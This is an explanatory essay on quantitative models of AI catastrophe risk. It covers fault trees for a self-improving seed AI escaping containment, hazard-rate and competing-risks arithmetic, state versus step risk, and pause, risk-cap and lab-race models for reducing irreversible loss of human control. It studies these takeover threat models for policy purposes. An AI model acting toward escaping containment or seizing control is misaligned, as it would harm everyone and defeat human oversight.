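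As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The agreement with the six-premise estimate is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. This is a range of judgments, and no amount of past data could narrow it the way data on more epidemics would narrow an estimate of their rate.

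### A fault tree without frequencies

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, the diagram engineers draw to show which combinations of failures cause an accident. An AND gate in the tree means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Their accident begins with a "seed" AI that designs successively better versions of itself until one is far more intelligent than humans. It requires six conditions:

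1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence becomes able to take control of the world.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The first two conditions concern arrival, and the other four make up p. Lower branches add detail. For example, building a seed AI by emulating a whole human brain requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins those steps. Barrett and Baum also mark where interventions such as review boards for risky research or restrictions built into the AI might help.

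Barrett and Baum had both worked on the model of inadvertent nuclear war, which also used a fault tree but included counts of actual false alarms. Their AI fault tree has only true-or-false values, because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They argue that analyzing AI catastrophe is not fundamentally different from analyzing other technological catastrophes. That seems right about the structure of the problem, but a fault tree doesn't provide the missing frequencies.

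In some places even the structure of the model is uncertain. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, and they label the gate connecting them "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one working measure is enough or all four are necessary. Suppose each measure has a 20 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the chance of failure is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing would do little to narrow that gap.

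The tree also gives a reason to think that p depends on the arrival date. A seed AI built early would run on slower hardware, which might make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain. But an early date also leaves less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Using the same p for every date assumes that these effects cancel out.

### One example in full

Suppose the hazard rate for the arrival of transformative AI is a = 10 percent a year, p is 10 percent whatever the date, and any catastrophe happens as soon as the AI arrives. The chance of arrival by year t is 1 − e^(−at). One arrival in ten is catastrophic, so the survival curve is

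S(t) = 1 − p(1 − e^(−at)).

The hazard rate for catastrophe is the speed at which this curve falls, divided by its height:

λ(t) = p a e^(−at) / (1 − p + p e^(−at)).

The hazard starts at p × a, or 1 percent a year. The last column of the table shows survival if the hazard stayed at 1 percent.

| Year | AI has arrived | Survival | Catastrophe hazard, per year | Survival at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
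| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 93.7% | 0.39% | 90.5% |
| 30 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.055% | 74.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 0.00005% | 36.8% |

The probability of survival levels off at 90 percent. Applying the first year's 1 percent risk to every year of the century would give a 63 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 percent.

The hazard falls even though the technology never becomes safer. If the world is still intact in year 10, there is a 39 percent chance that AI hasn't arrived yet and a 61 percent chance that it arrived safely. Only the first case still carries the 1 percent risk, so the hazard in year 10 is 39 percent of 1 percent, or 0.39 percent.

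The 0.39 percent figure is a forecast made in year 0, and people living in year 10 would be wrong to use it, because they will presumably know whether transformative AI has arrived. If it hasn't, they face the full 1 percent a year. If it has, and they survived, they face no further risk of this kind, assuming that the danger ends with the transition.

### Cured patients and rival outcomes

Medical statisticians already have models for curves that level off. After cancer treatment, some patients relapse and others never will, so the curve for time without a relapse flattens out above zero. A cure fraction model describes it as

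S(t) = c + (1 − c)S₁(t),

where c is the cure fraction, the share of patients who will never relapse, and S₁(t) is the survival curve for the rest. In the AI example, the "cured" cases are worlds in which the transition would go safely, so c is 0.9 and S₁(t) is e^(−at). Davidson's 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible would add a second cured group, since AI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe on arrival. The curve would then level off at 91 percent.

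A competing risks model describes the same example as a race between two outcomes, a safe transition with a hazard rate of 9 percent a year and a failed one with a hazard rate of 1 percent. Whichever happens first rules out the other. The chance of a failed transition by year t is the failed share of the total rate multiplied by the chance that either has happened:

(1/10) × (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

A common mistake in medical studies is to treat patients who die of something else as if they had left the study and could still relapse. The equivalent mistake here would be to treat worlds that have made a safe transition as still exposed to the 1 percent hazard, which gives exactly the same 63 percent as extending the first year's rate.

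The competing-risks model also helps compare policies. A general slowdown that halved both rates would delay the danger but still leave the century's risk at 9.9 percent. Halving only the rate of failed transitions would cut it to 5.3 percent. A slowdown therefore lowers the total risk substantially only if people use the extra time to make failure less likely, or if it postpones the transition beyond the period they care about.

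### Why one world cannot reveal p

Doctors can estimate a cure fraction because they follow many patients until relapses become rare, but humanity has only one world to observe, and it hasn't reached the point where the survival curve would level off.

Years without transformative AI provide no evidence about p, the chance that the transition fails. The probability of t such years is e^(−at), where a is the arrival rate, and it doesn't depend on p. A record of such years should therefore lower a modeler's estimate of a and leave the estimate of p unchanged. In the nuclear case, by contrast, years without a catastrophe were evidence about the danger itself.

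Watching even a large set of worlds for only a few years would reveal little about their long-run risk, because early survival depends mainly on the product p × a, while long-run risk depends on p. Suppose one set has a = 10 percent and p = 10 percent, and another has a = 2 percent and p = 50 percent. Both start with a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year. After five years, 96.1 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second survive. After a century, 90 percent of the first set and 57 percent of the second survive.

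The estimate of p can still change during the quiet years. Researchers may learn something about p by testing weaker systems, and a modeler who thinks late arrivals are safer should lower p as the years pass. These changes are based on the tests or on a theory about timing, not on the absence of a catastrophe.

A safe arrival would finally provide some direct evidence about p, but only from a single case.

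### What an annual figure leaves out

Forecasters often state AI risk as a cumulative probability, such as "10 percent by 2100". Over the 74 years from 2026, that is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.142 percent a year. The table compares this with two arrival models that also give 10 percent by 2100. In the first, transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 10 percent a year and has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe once it arrives. In the second, the constant arrival rate is lower, giving a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2100, and the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 20 percent.

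| | Constant 0.142% a year | Early arrival, p = 10% | Uncertain arrival, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in the next 10 years | 1.4% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by 2200 | 22% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance of catastrophe once AI arrives | not defined | 10% | 20% |

The loss in the last row is probably the worst. Suppose a laboratory announces next year that it is about to complete a transformative system. Someone with the original two factors would raise their estimate of the immediate danger to 10 or 20 percent, but someone with only the annual figure would have no way to update it. Annual figures also make waiting look dangerous, because each extra year seems to add 0.142 percent, whereas in the two arrival models a year in which AI doesn't arrive adds no risk.

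An annual rate can still be useful for the arrival date alone. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) discounted the later benefits of research by the annual chance that past trends might stop being a guide to the future. He started from a panel at the funder Open Philanthropy, whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. Spread evenly over twenty years, these are annual chances of 0.5 and 3 percent. He chose 1.6 percent a year for transformative AI, which gives 27.5 percent by 2043, and raised the rate to 2 percent to include other causes of extinction or economic upheaval.

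This was a reasonable simplification for a discount rate, but it treats disagreement among forecasters as a constant annual risk. If each end of the panel's range got half the weight, the chance of AGI by 2043 would again be 27.5 percent. The chance over a century would be 68 percent, rather than the 80 percent given by a constant 1.6 percent a year. The average hazard falls over time because a long wait would suggest that the forecasters with the lower rate were right.

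Clancy's figure is now mainly of historical interest. He also looked at forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk, which implied only a 0.05 to 0.7 percent chance per year that the world would change that drastically, through explosive growth or catastrophe. He thought this range was probably too low, and many forecasts from 2026 imply much higher rates.

### Arrival forecasts in 2026

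The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports some of the more cautious forecasts. The median expert on its panel gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expects it around 2050. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, is around 2047 on the same condition. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

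The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and their median probability of that is 80 percent. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or roughly 40 percent rather than 50 percent. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people. It implies a hazard of about 2.1 percent a year until 2050 and 2.2 percent a year for the rest of the century, so a constant rate fits these forecasts surprisingly well.

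Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters, had much earlier dates. In July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass tests that include an exam and a video game. The question about the first general AI system has harder tests, including one in which a robot assembles a model car.

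| Forecast | Chance and date | Equivalent constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 40% by 2050 | 2.1% a year |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 50% by October 2032 | 11% a year |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 50% by August 2028 | 33% a year |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides AI's arrival into stages. One is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. The group's AI 2027 forecast gave this stage roughly a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic.

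To compare forecasters, FutureSearch defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans. It admits that this definition fits the views of some forecasters only loosely. According to 80,000 Hours, the heads of AI companies gave forecasts in January 2025 that put a 25 percent chance on AGI as early as 2026, but their definition of AGI was unclear. 80,000 Hours also warns that people who forecast current events well may not do as well with radically new ones.

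The definition matters even more when someone multiplies an arrival forecast by p, because both have to refer to the same event. Carlsmith's 8 percent applies once it is possible to build systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at certain tasks. An AI could pass the Metaculus tests for weak generality without being such a system, so multiplying the forecast for those tests by 8 percent would give the danger a precise starting date that might be wrong. An automated programmer isn't necessarily transformative either, although it might soon help build something that is.

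With consistent definitions, the choice of arrival forecast mostly affects the timing of the risk. If p is 10 percent, the arrival hazards in the table imply starting catastrophe hazards of 0.2 to 3.3 percent a year. If transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, the total chance of catastrophe is 10 percent under every forecast.

### Regulating by conditional forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes basing regulation on conditional probabilities. An outside agency would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. For each company, the models would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if it continued its planned work. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a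 pause in development. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

Each forecast would have to specify five things, which Abaluck illustrates with an imagined future model:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use by outside software before June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
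| Outcome | A biological incident that kills at least a million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the AI | Access to GPT-7 was essential or contributed substantially |

This is far more precise than "10 percent by 2100", and it includes the conditional probability that an annual figure leaves out. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is about 1 percent, because transformative AI probably won't arrive that year. A regulator who acts when the annual risk reaches 5 percent would therefore do nothing. If the regulator instead used the chance of catastrophe given arrival, which is 10 percent, they would act before anyone released the system.

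The proposal depends on forecasts that nobody has yet shown to be reliable. Abaluck finds that the best AI models are now about as accurate as the median forecaster from the general public, but worse than superforecasters. He would test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and supplement them with human forecasts until they catch up. Such tests can show whether a model predicts ordinary events well, but not whether its 2 percent estimate for a disaster should have been 0.2 or 20 percent, because almost none of those disasters would have happened in any case.

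Abaluck also distinguishes a conditional forecast from a forecast of what a decision would cause. Suppose a company would skip the safeguards only if its own tests had shown a model to be harmless. The chance of disaster given a release without safeguards would then be low, even though forcing the company to release any model that way could be dangerous. A regulator needs the causal forecast to choose a policy, but that forecast depends heavily on the policy's details. Abaluck settles for the conditional forecast as a signal that some action is necessary.

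He mostly leaves open how much risk would justify a pause. He thinks a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year is clearly high enough for immediate action, but notes that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown.

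## Risk that grows with time and risk that grows with progress

Splitting AI risk into an arrival date and a chance of failure treats the transition as a single moment. If the transition lasts for months or years, the total risk may also depend on how fast developers move through it. State risk accumulates with time, so a slower transition adds more of it, while step risk comes from each advance and may stay the same if developers slow down. Several economists have combined the two in one equation to work out when delay lowers the chance of catastrophe.

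### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the overall pace of technological development affects the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Suppose first that all risk is state risk. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate while the world is at that level. If technology advances at speed dA/dt, the world spends 1/(dA/dt) units of time on each unit of progress. The cumulative hazard is therefore

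H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

added up over levels of technology instead of years. Going faster makes the denominator larger and H smaller.

For example, suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technological development that carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and takes 50 years at the present pace. The cumulative hazard is 0.10, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the pace, the stage takes 25 years and the chance falls to 4.9 percent. In this model acceleration lowers the total risk, although people living at the start of it might see the annual risk rise sooner than it otherwise would have and conclude that speed was making the world less safe.

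If technology instead stops permanently at a level where the hazard is positive, H grows without bound and catastrophe becomes certain. In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but the world would face the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

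The argument is correct, but at a low hazard rate the catastrophe may still be thousands of years away. The result also doesn't show whether better technology is safer. If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any ordinary pace of growth, so a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely, though it could still bring it sooner.

A more practical limitation is that the model assumes everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of A. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite, because technology grows too fast for the same safety factor to offset it. Accelerating AI alone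 looks more like this example than like a balanced acceleration, unless AI safety research speeds up as well.

### Safety as something richer societies buy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner choose a safety policy x between 0 and 1. Consumption is A multiplied by x, so a lower x costs money, but it also reduces the hazard:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology is always more dangerous here if policy stays the same.

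With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and the planner halves x, consumption stays the same and the hazard falls by half. If technology kept growing at a steady rate, a society that spent all its growth on safety this way would have a finite cumulative hazard, and so some chance of surviving forever. Whether it would choose to spend that much depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. If that appeal fades quickly enough, the hazard first rises and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

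This argument is about what a sensible planner would do. It applies less well to companies that compete to build AI and bear only part of the risk they create, a problem that also appears in models of racing.

### When the danger comes from moving

With step risk, the hazard depends on the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as

(dA/dt)^ζ × f(A, x),

where f measures how dangerous an advance is at a given level of technology and policy, and ζ measures how sensitive the danger is to speed. To get the risk per unit of progress, divide by dA/dt, which leaves (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) × f(A, x).

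At ζ = 1, the risk of each advance does not depend on speed. Each advance is like an experiment that has the same chance of disaster whenever someone does it, so doing the experiments sooner changes only when a disaster might happen. Above 1, faster progress makes each advance more dangerous. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the step risk for the same progress, as might happen if developers had half as long to study each system before building the next.

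The table adds state risk and step risk for a hypothetical stretch of progress with ζ = 2. At today's speed, state risk contributes 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and step risk contributes 0.18.

| Speed, relative to today | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.218 | 20% |
| One third | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Same | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 18% |
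| Double | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 31% |

Very slow progress is dangerous because the state risk grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, while the step risk can't fall below zero. The safest speed is therefore above zero whenever there is any state risk. For this reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

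However, a positive safest speed can still be slow. In the example it is a third of today's speed, so accelerating would raise the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the safest rate may easily be high, but that depends on ζ and on how the state risk compares with the step risk, and nobody has measured any of these. A permanent halt would also avoid the step risk of every later advance. Someone who cares about the next few centuries and thinks the state risk is tiny could reasonably prefer a halt, even though the probability of catastrophe would approach one over time.

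### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same accounting to AI over months instead of centuries. His model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

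F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at 0 and grows with research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

| Term | Meaning | During a pause in capability research |
|---|---|---|
| h(F) | State hazard: the danger per month of having a model of capability F in operation | Stays the same |
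| k(F) × dF/dt | Step hazard: the danger of training stronger models, which depends on the pace | Falls to zero |
| e^(−S) | The share of the danger that remains after safety research | Keeps shrinking if safety research continues |

Gan measures knowledge, S, by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. The step hazard is proportional to the pace, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of ζ = 1. Without safety research, going slower would therefore add state risk and leave step risk unchanged, so going faster would be safer. Delay can reduce risk in this model mainly because it gives researchers time to raise S before the more dangerous models arrive.

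### Eighteen months at 75 percent

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. In its worked example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is a hazard rate of 7.7 percent a month.

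In Gan's scenario, that average fits almost none of the months. AI helps with AI research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, reaching the halfway point only after about 15 months. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes from the upper half of the capability scale, and therefore from the last three months.

| Period | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe for a world that reaches this period |
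|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 months | 0.35 | 2.3% | 29% |
| Last 3 months | 1.04 | 35% | 65% |
| All 18 months | 1.39 | 7.7% | 75% |

The average is more than three times too high for the first period and about four and a half times too low for the second. Even these two figures average over a steep rise in the hazard, from 0.47 percent a month at the start to 120 percent a month at the end. A hazard can exceed 100 percent a month because it is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at its final level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

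The shape of the curve also determines what people can learn from a quiet start. If the hazard were a constant 7.7 percent a month, a world would have only a 31 percent chance of surviving the first 15 months, so surviving them would be reassuring. On Gan's curve the chance is 71 percent, and a world that survives still has most of the danger ahead of it.

All these figures are judgments, not estimates from data. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers its figures as examples. Gan also calls them judgments, and he supplied the steep rise in hazard himself. He cites other, much lower forecasts of the danger, including 25 percent for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 5 to 10 percent from the median AI researcher in surveys.

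### What a pause does

A month's pause has a cost and a benefit in Gan's model. The cost is a month of state hazard from the current model. The benefit is the knowledge researchers gain in that month, which reduces all the hazard still to come. If a month of research adds m to S, the remaining cumulative hazard is A and the state hazard is w, then a short pause saves about

m × A − w

per month. (A here is hazard, and no longer the level of technology.)

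At the beginning of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. This benefit shrinks as less hazard lies ahead and the model in operation becomes more dangerous, and it falls to zero by month 15.9. Just before the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month and new knowledge has almost no remaining hazard to reduce, so in this model a pause at that point would be a serious mistake.

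In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent if safety research continues at its usual rate and development then resumes on its original schedule. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce this drop, matching the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of outside risk assessment could bring the risk down to around 40 percent. If the lab also moves the computing power it had used for capability research into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the risk falls to 15 percent.

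Gan also tests whether a later pause would be better, since safety researchers may learn more from stronger models. If safety research triples in productivity during takeoff, the best time to begin the pause is still the start of takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the final models, the best time moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. So in the cases he tests, waiting for better models reduces the risk little if at all, and starting too late could increase it a lot.

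If safety research achieves nothing, however, limiting capability research to a fixed, smaller share of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in one of Gan's examples, because the world spends longer at every dangerous level. An early pause still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. After month 12.8, waiting adds more risk than the faster passage removes.

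I wouldn't put much weight on that 4.7-point gain, because it depends on ζ being 1. Many people worry about an overhang, their term for the burst of speed after a pause. If step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, as in the example with ζ = 2, that burst could make the pause harmful.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow frontier AI in the United States: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a rule that companies may use only older models to automate their research, and a limit on risk. It considers the risk limit the best option if governments can make it work, and gives the example of requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month.

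That figure is an average. A total risk of 40 percent is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies, which a company would use up in 17 months at 1 percent a month. If regulation lengthened the takeoff period to 30 months, the same total would allow only about 0.6 percent a month. The AI Futures Project adds that the early months might carry less risk than later ones, so a regulator would set the monthly maximum higher than the average.

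When a risk is stationary, its average equals its maximum, so a monthly cap fixes the total once the period is known. But if the hazard rises as steeply as Gan's, a cap has no effect for most of the takeoff period. His hazard starts at about 0.16 percent a month per company, a sixth of the limit. At full speed, the three companies reach their combined limit of 3 percent a month only after about eleven months. From then on the cap restricts their speed. Without that restriction, their combined hazard would reach forty times the cap by the end.

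If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75, a curve of the same shape would stay below 3 percent a month until about month 17. A fixed cap automatically restricts companies less when AI is less dangerous, which is an advantage over a fixed pause. But somebody has to know the hazard to apply the cap.

Outside assessors would have to supply that number. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several organizations the same access to each company that its employees have. Each organization would estimate the risk for a specific future period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate future risk because a check after an irreversible disaster would come too late.

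Nobody could verify the estimates by whether a catastrophe occurred. A company that ran a risk of 3 percent a month would have a 70 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89 percent for a company that kept to 1 percent. An assessor who was wrong by a factor of three would therefore probably seem accurate. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that a limit on near-term risk might give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. It also notes that an outside risk report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical risk estimates.

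The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover counts as irreversible. That might be when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centers, or only after a billion people have died. Governments might still be able to act at the first point but not at the second, and the two points would have different probabilities.

American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of one percent a month is about one in 70,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high, but still thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to meet.

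### Meeting a cap and a deadline together

A cap on risk could delay AI for a long time, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months at any stage of development. He sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month for the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

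He begins with the final model. Operating it without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Pausing doesn't remove this hazard, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. If a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Whether that is enough is uncertain, because the figure of 2.9 months depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If its productivity is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) of the assumed level, no policy can keep both promises.

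Gan then constructs a policy that works if safety research is slightly more productive. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original full-speed capability schedule one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the lab can reproduce its original research effort with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would.

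At the 69 percent level, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75 percent figure is for fully productive safety research, and less productive research would make a full-speed takeoff more dangerous. In exchange for the lower risk, customers get no AI services from the lab for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

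The monthly ceiling alone would not keep the chance of catastrophe near 8 percent. A lab that stayed at the ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance of catastrophe and more dangerous than going at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until the last moment. A regulator could instead limit cumulative hazard. A limit of 0.105 would hold the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, however the lab spread the hazard over time.

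Unlike a budget of time or computing power, a cap on danger still limits the danger if safety research is less productive than expected. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, a rule that fixes computing shares would produce AI on the same dates but with more danger. A cap would hold the danger at the same level but extend the delay to 25 months in his simulations, past the deadline. Regulators would have to decide in advance whether to exceed the cap or miss the deadline.

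Gan's productivity thresholds are nearly the same whether the full-speed risk is 75 or 5 percent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. The 8 percent figure is much less robust because it describes one hypothetical policy in a model in which labs follow the rules and the inputs are another group's illustrative guesses.

### Races and agreements

Real labs may not want to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same hazard equation but lets three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. A lab that moves faster is more likely to win the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would destroy all three.

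When the labs race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. The 18 months is an input, since Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the labs chose that speed, while the 69 months is a result of the model. The rule counts only the labs' payoffs, so their own interest in surviving would be enough to make them go almost four times as slowly if each could be sure that the others would too.

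Making the labs put more of their computing power into safety without limiting their speed helps less. If each has to put in 25 percent, the risk from racing is still 53.6 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to do little to slow development because it covers audits and safety controls but not speed.

A takeoff period of 69 months would be 51 months late, far beyond the year that one country could supposedly delay alone. Longer delays need an agreement with the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on pauses between countries, estimates that the chance of global catastrophe is 6.7 percent if both sides pause for 24 months and 2.3 percent if they pause for 36. A leader that pauses alone has only 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the risk is 29 percent even with the best timing.

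These results are sensitive to the length of the takeoff period. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the same two mutual pauses leave risks of 26.1 and 10.3 percent, and the lone pause leaves 49 percent. The ranking stays the same, but doubling the guessed length roughly quadruples the risk under the mutual pauses.

### What a year of delay is worth

Before these models, most analyses of delay treated the arrival of AI as one event. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point a year. Waiting would also prolong exposure to the state risk from everything else. Using Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters,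 McAleese estimated this risk at 0.003 percent a year, about 300 times less than the yearly reduction in AI risk.

On those numbers, a delay of 1,000 years would add only about 3 percent of state risk. McAleese thought the step risks of other technologies were a stronger reason to hurry. If engineered pathogens or something unforeseen arrives first, humanity has to face it without a well-behaved superintelligence to help. Ord's estimates for these dangers combine to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI.

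McAleese left open whether delay is better on balance, but his figures suggest that it is. His 8 percent state risk, spread evenly over a century, is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while each year of delay reduces AI risk by a full percentage point. This result depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. His state risk includes only outcomes from which humanity never recovers. If it also included full-scale nuclear war, Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year would cancel the entire gain from delay, assuming that superintelligence would have prevented the war.

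*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already given a general rule for this kind of choice. If the background hazard is m a year and a launch at time t fails with probability p(t), the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

The chance of surviving until launch and then launching successfully is highest when the proportional growth rate of 1 − p, the chance that the launch itself succeeds, equals the background hazard rate. Delaying the launch for another year of safety work raises the overall chance before that date and lowers it afterward.

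The best length of delay then depends heavily on what counts as background hazard. Suppose p starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. The best delay is about 71 years if the only background hazard is McAleese's 0.003 percent a year, but about nine years if the hazard is 2.5 percent a year. The first figure shouldn't be taken literally, because safety research is unlikely to keep up the same pace for 71 years, but the difference between the two explains much of the disagreement about delay.

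Bostrom uses a figure close to the second, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They are dying all the time of disease and old age. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, which corresponds to 2.5 percent a year, and about 1,400 years if superintelligence succeeds and cures aging. Launching at once then raises average life expectancy if

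(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 97 percent.

The 97 percent is a break-even point in life-years that excludes future generations. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a post introducing the paper, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyze timing from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk but set this aside, and that finding the best date all things considered would require including other factors. His optimal dates and Gan's therefore can't be treated as rival answers, and someone who accepts both calculations would still have to decide whose deaths to count before choosing a launch date.

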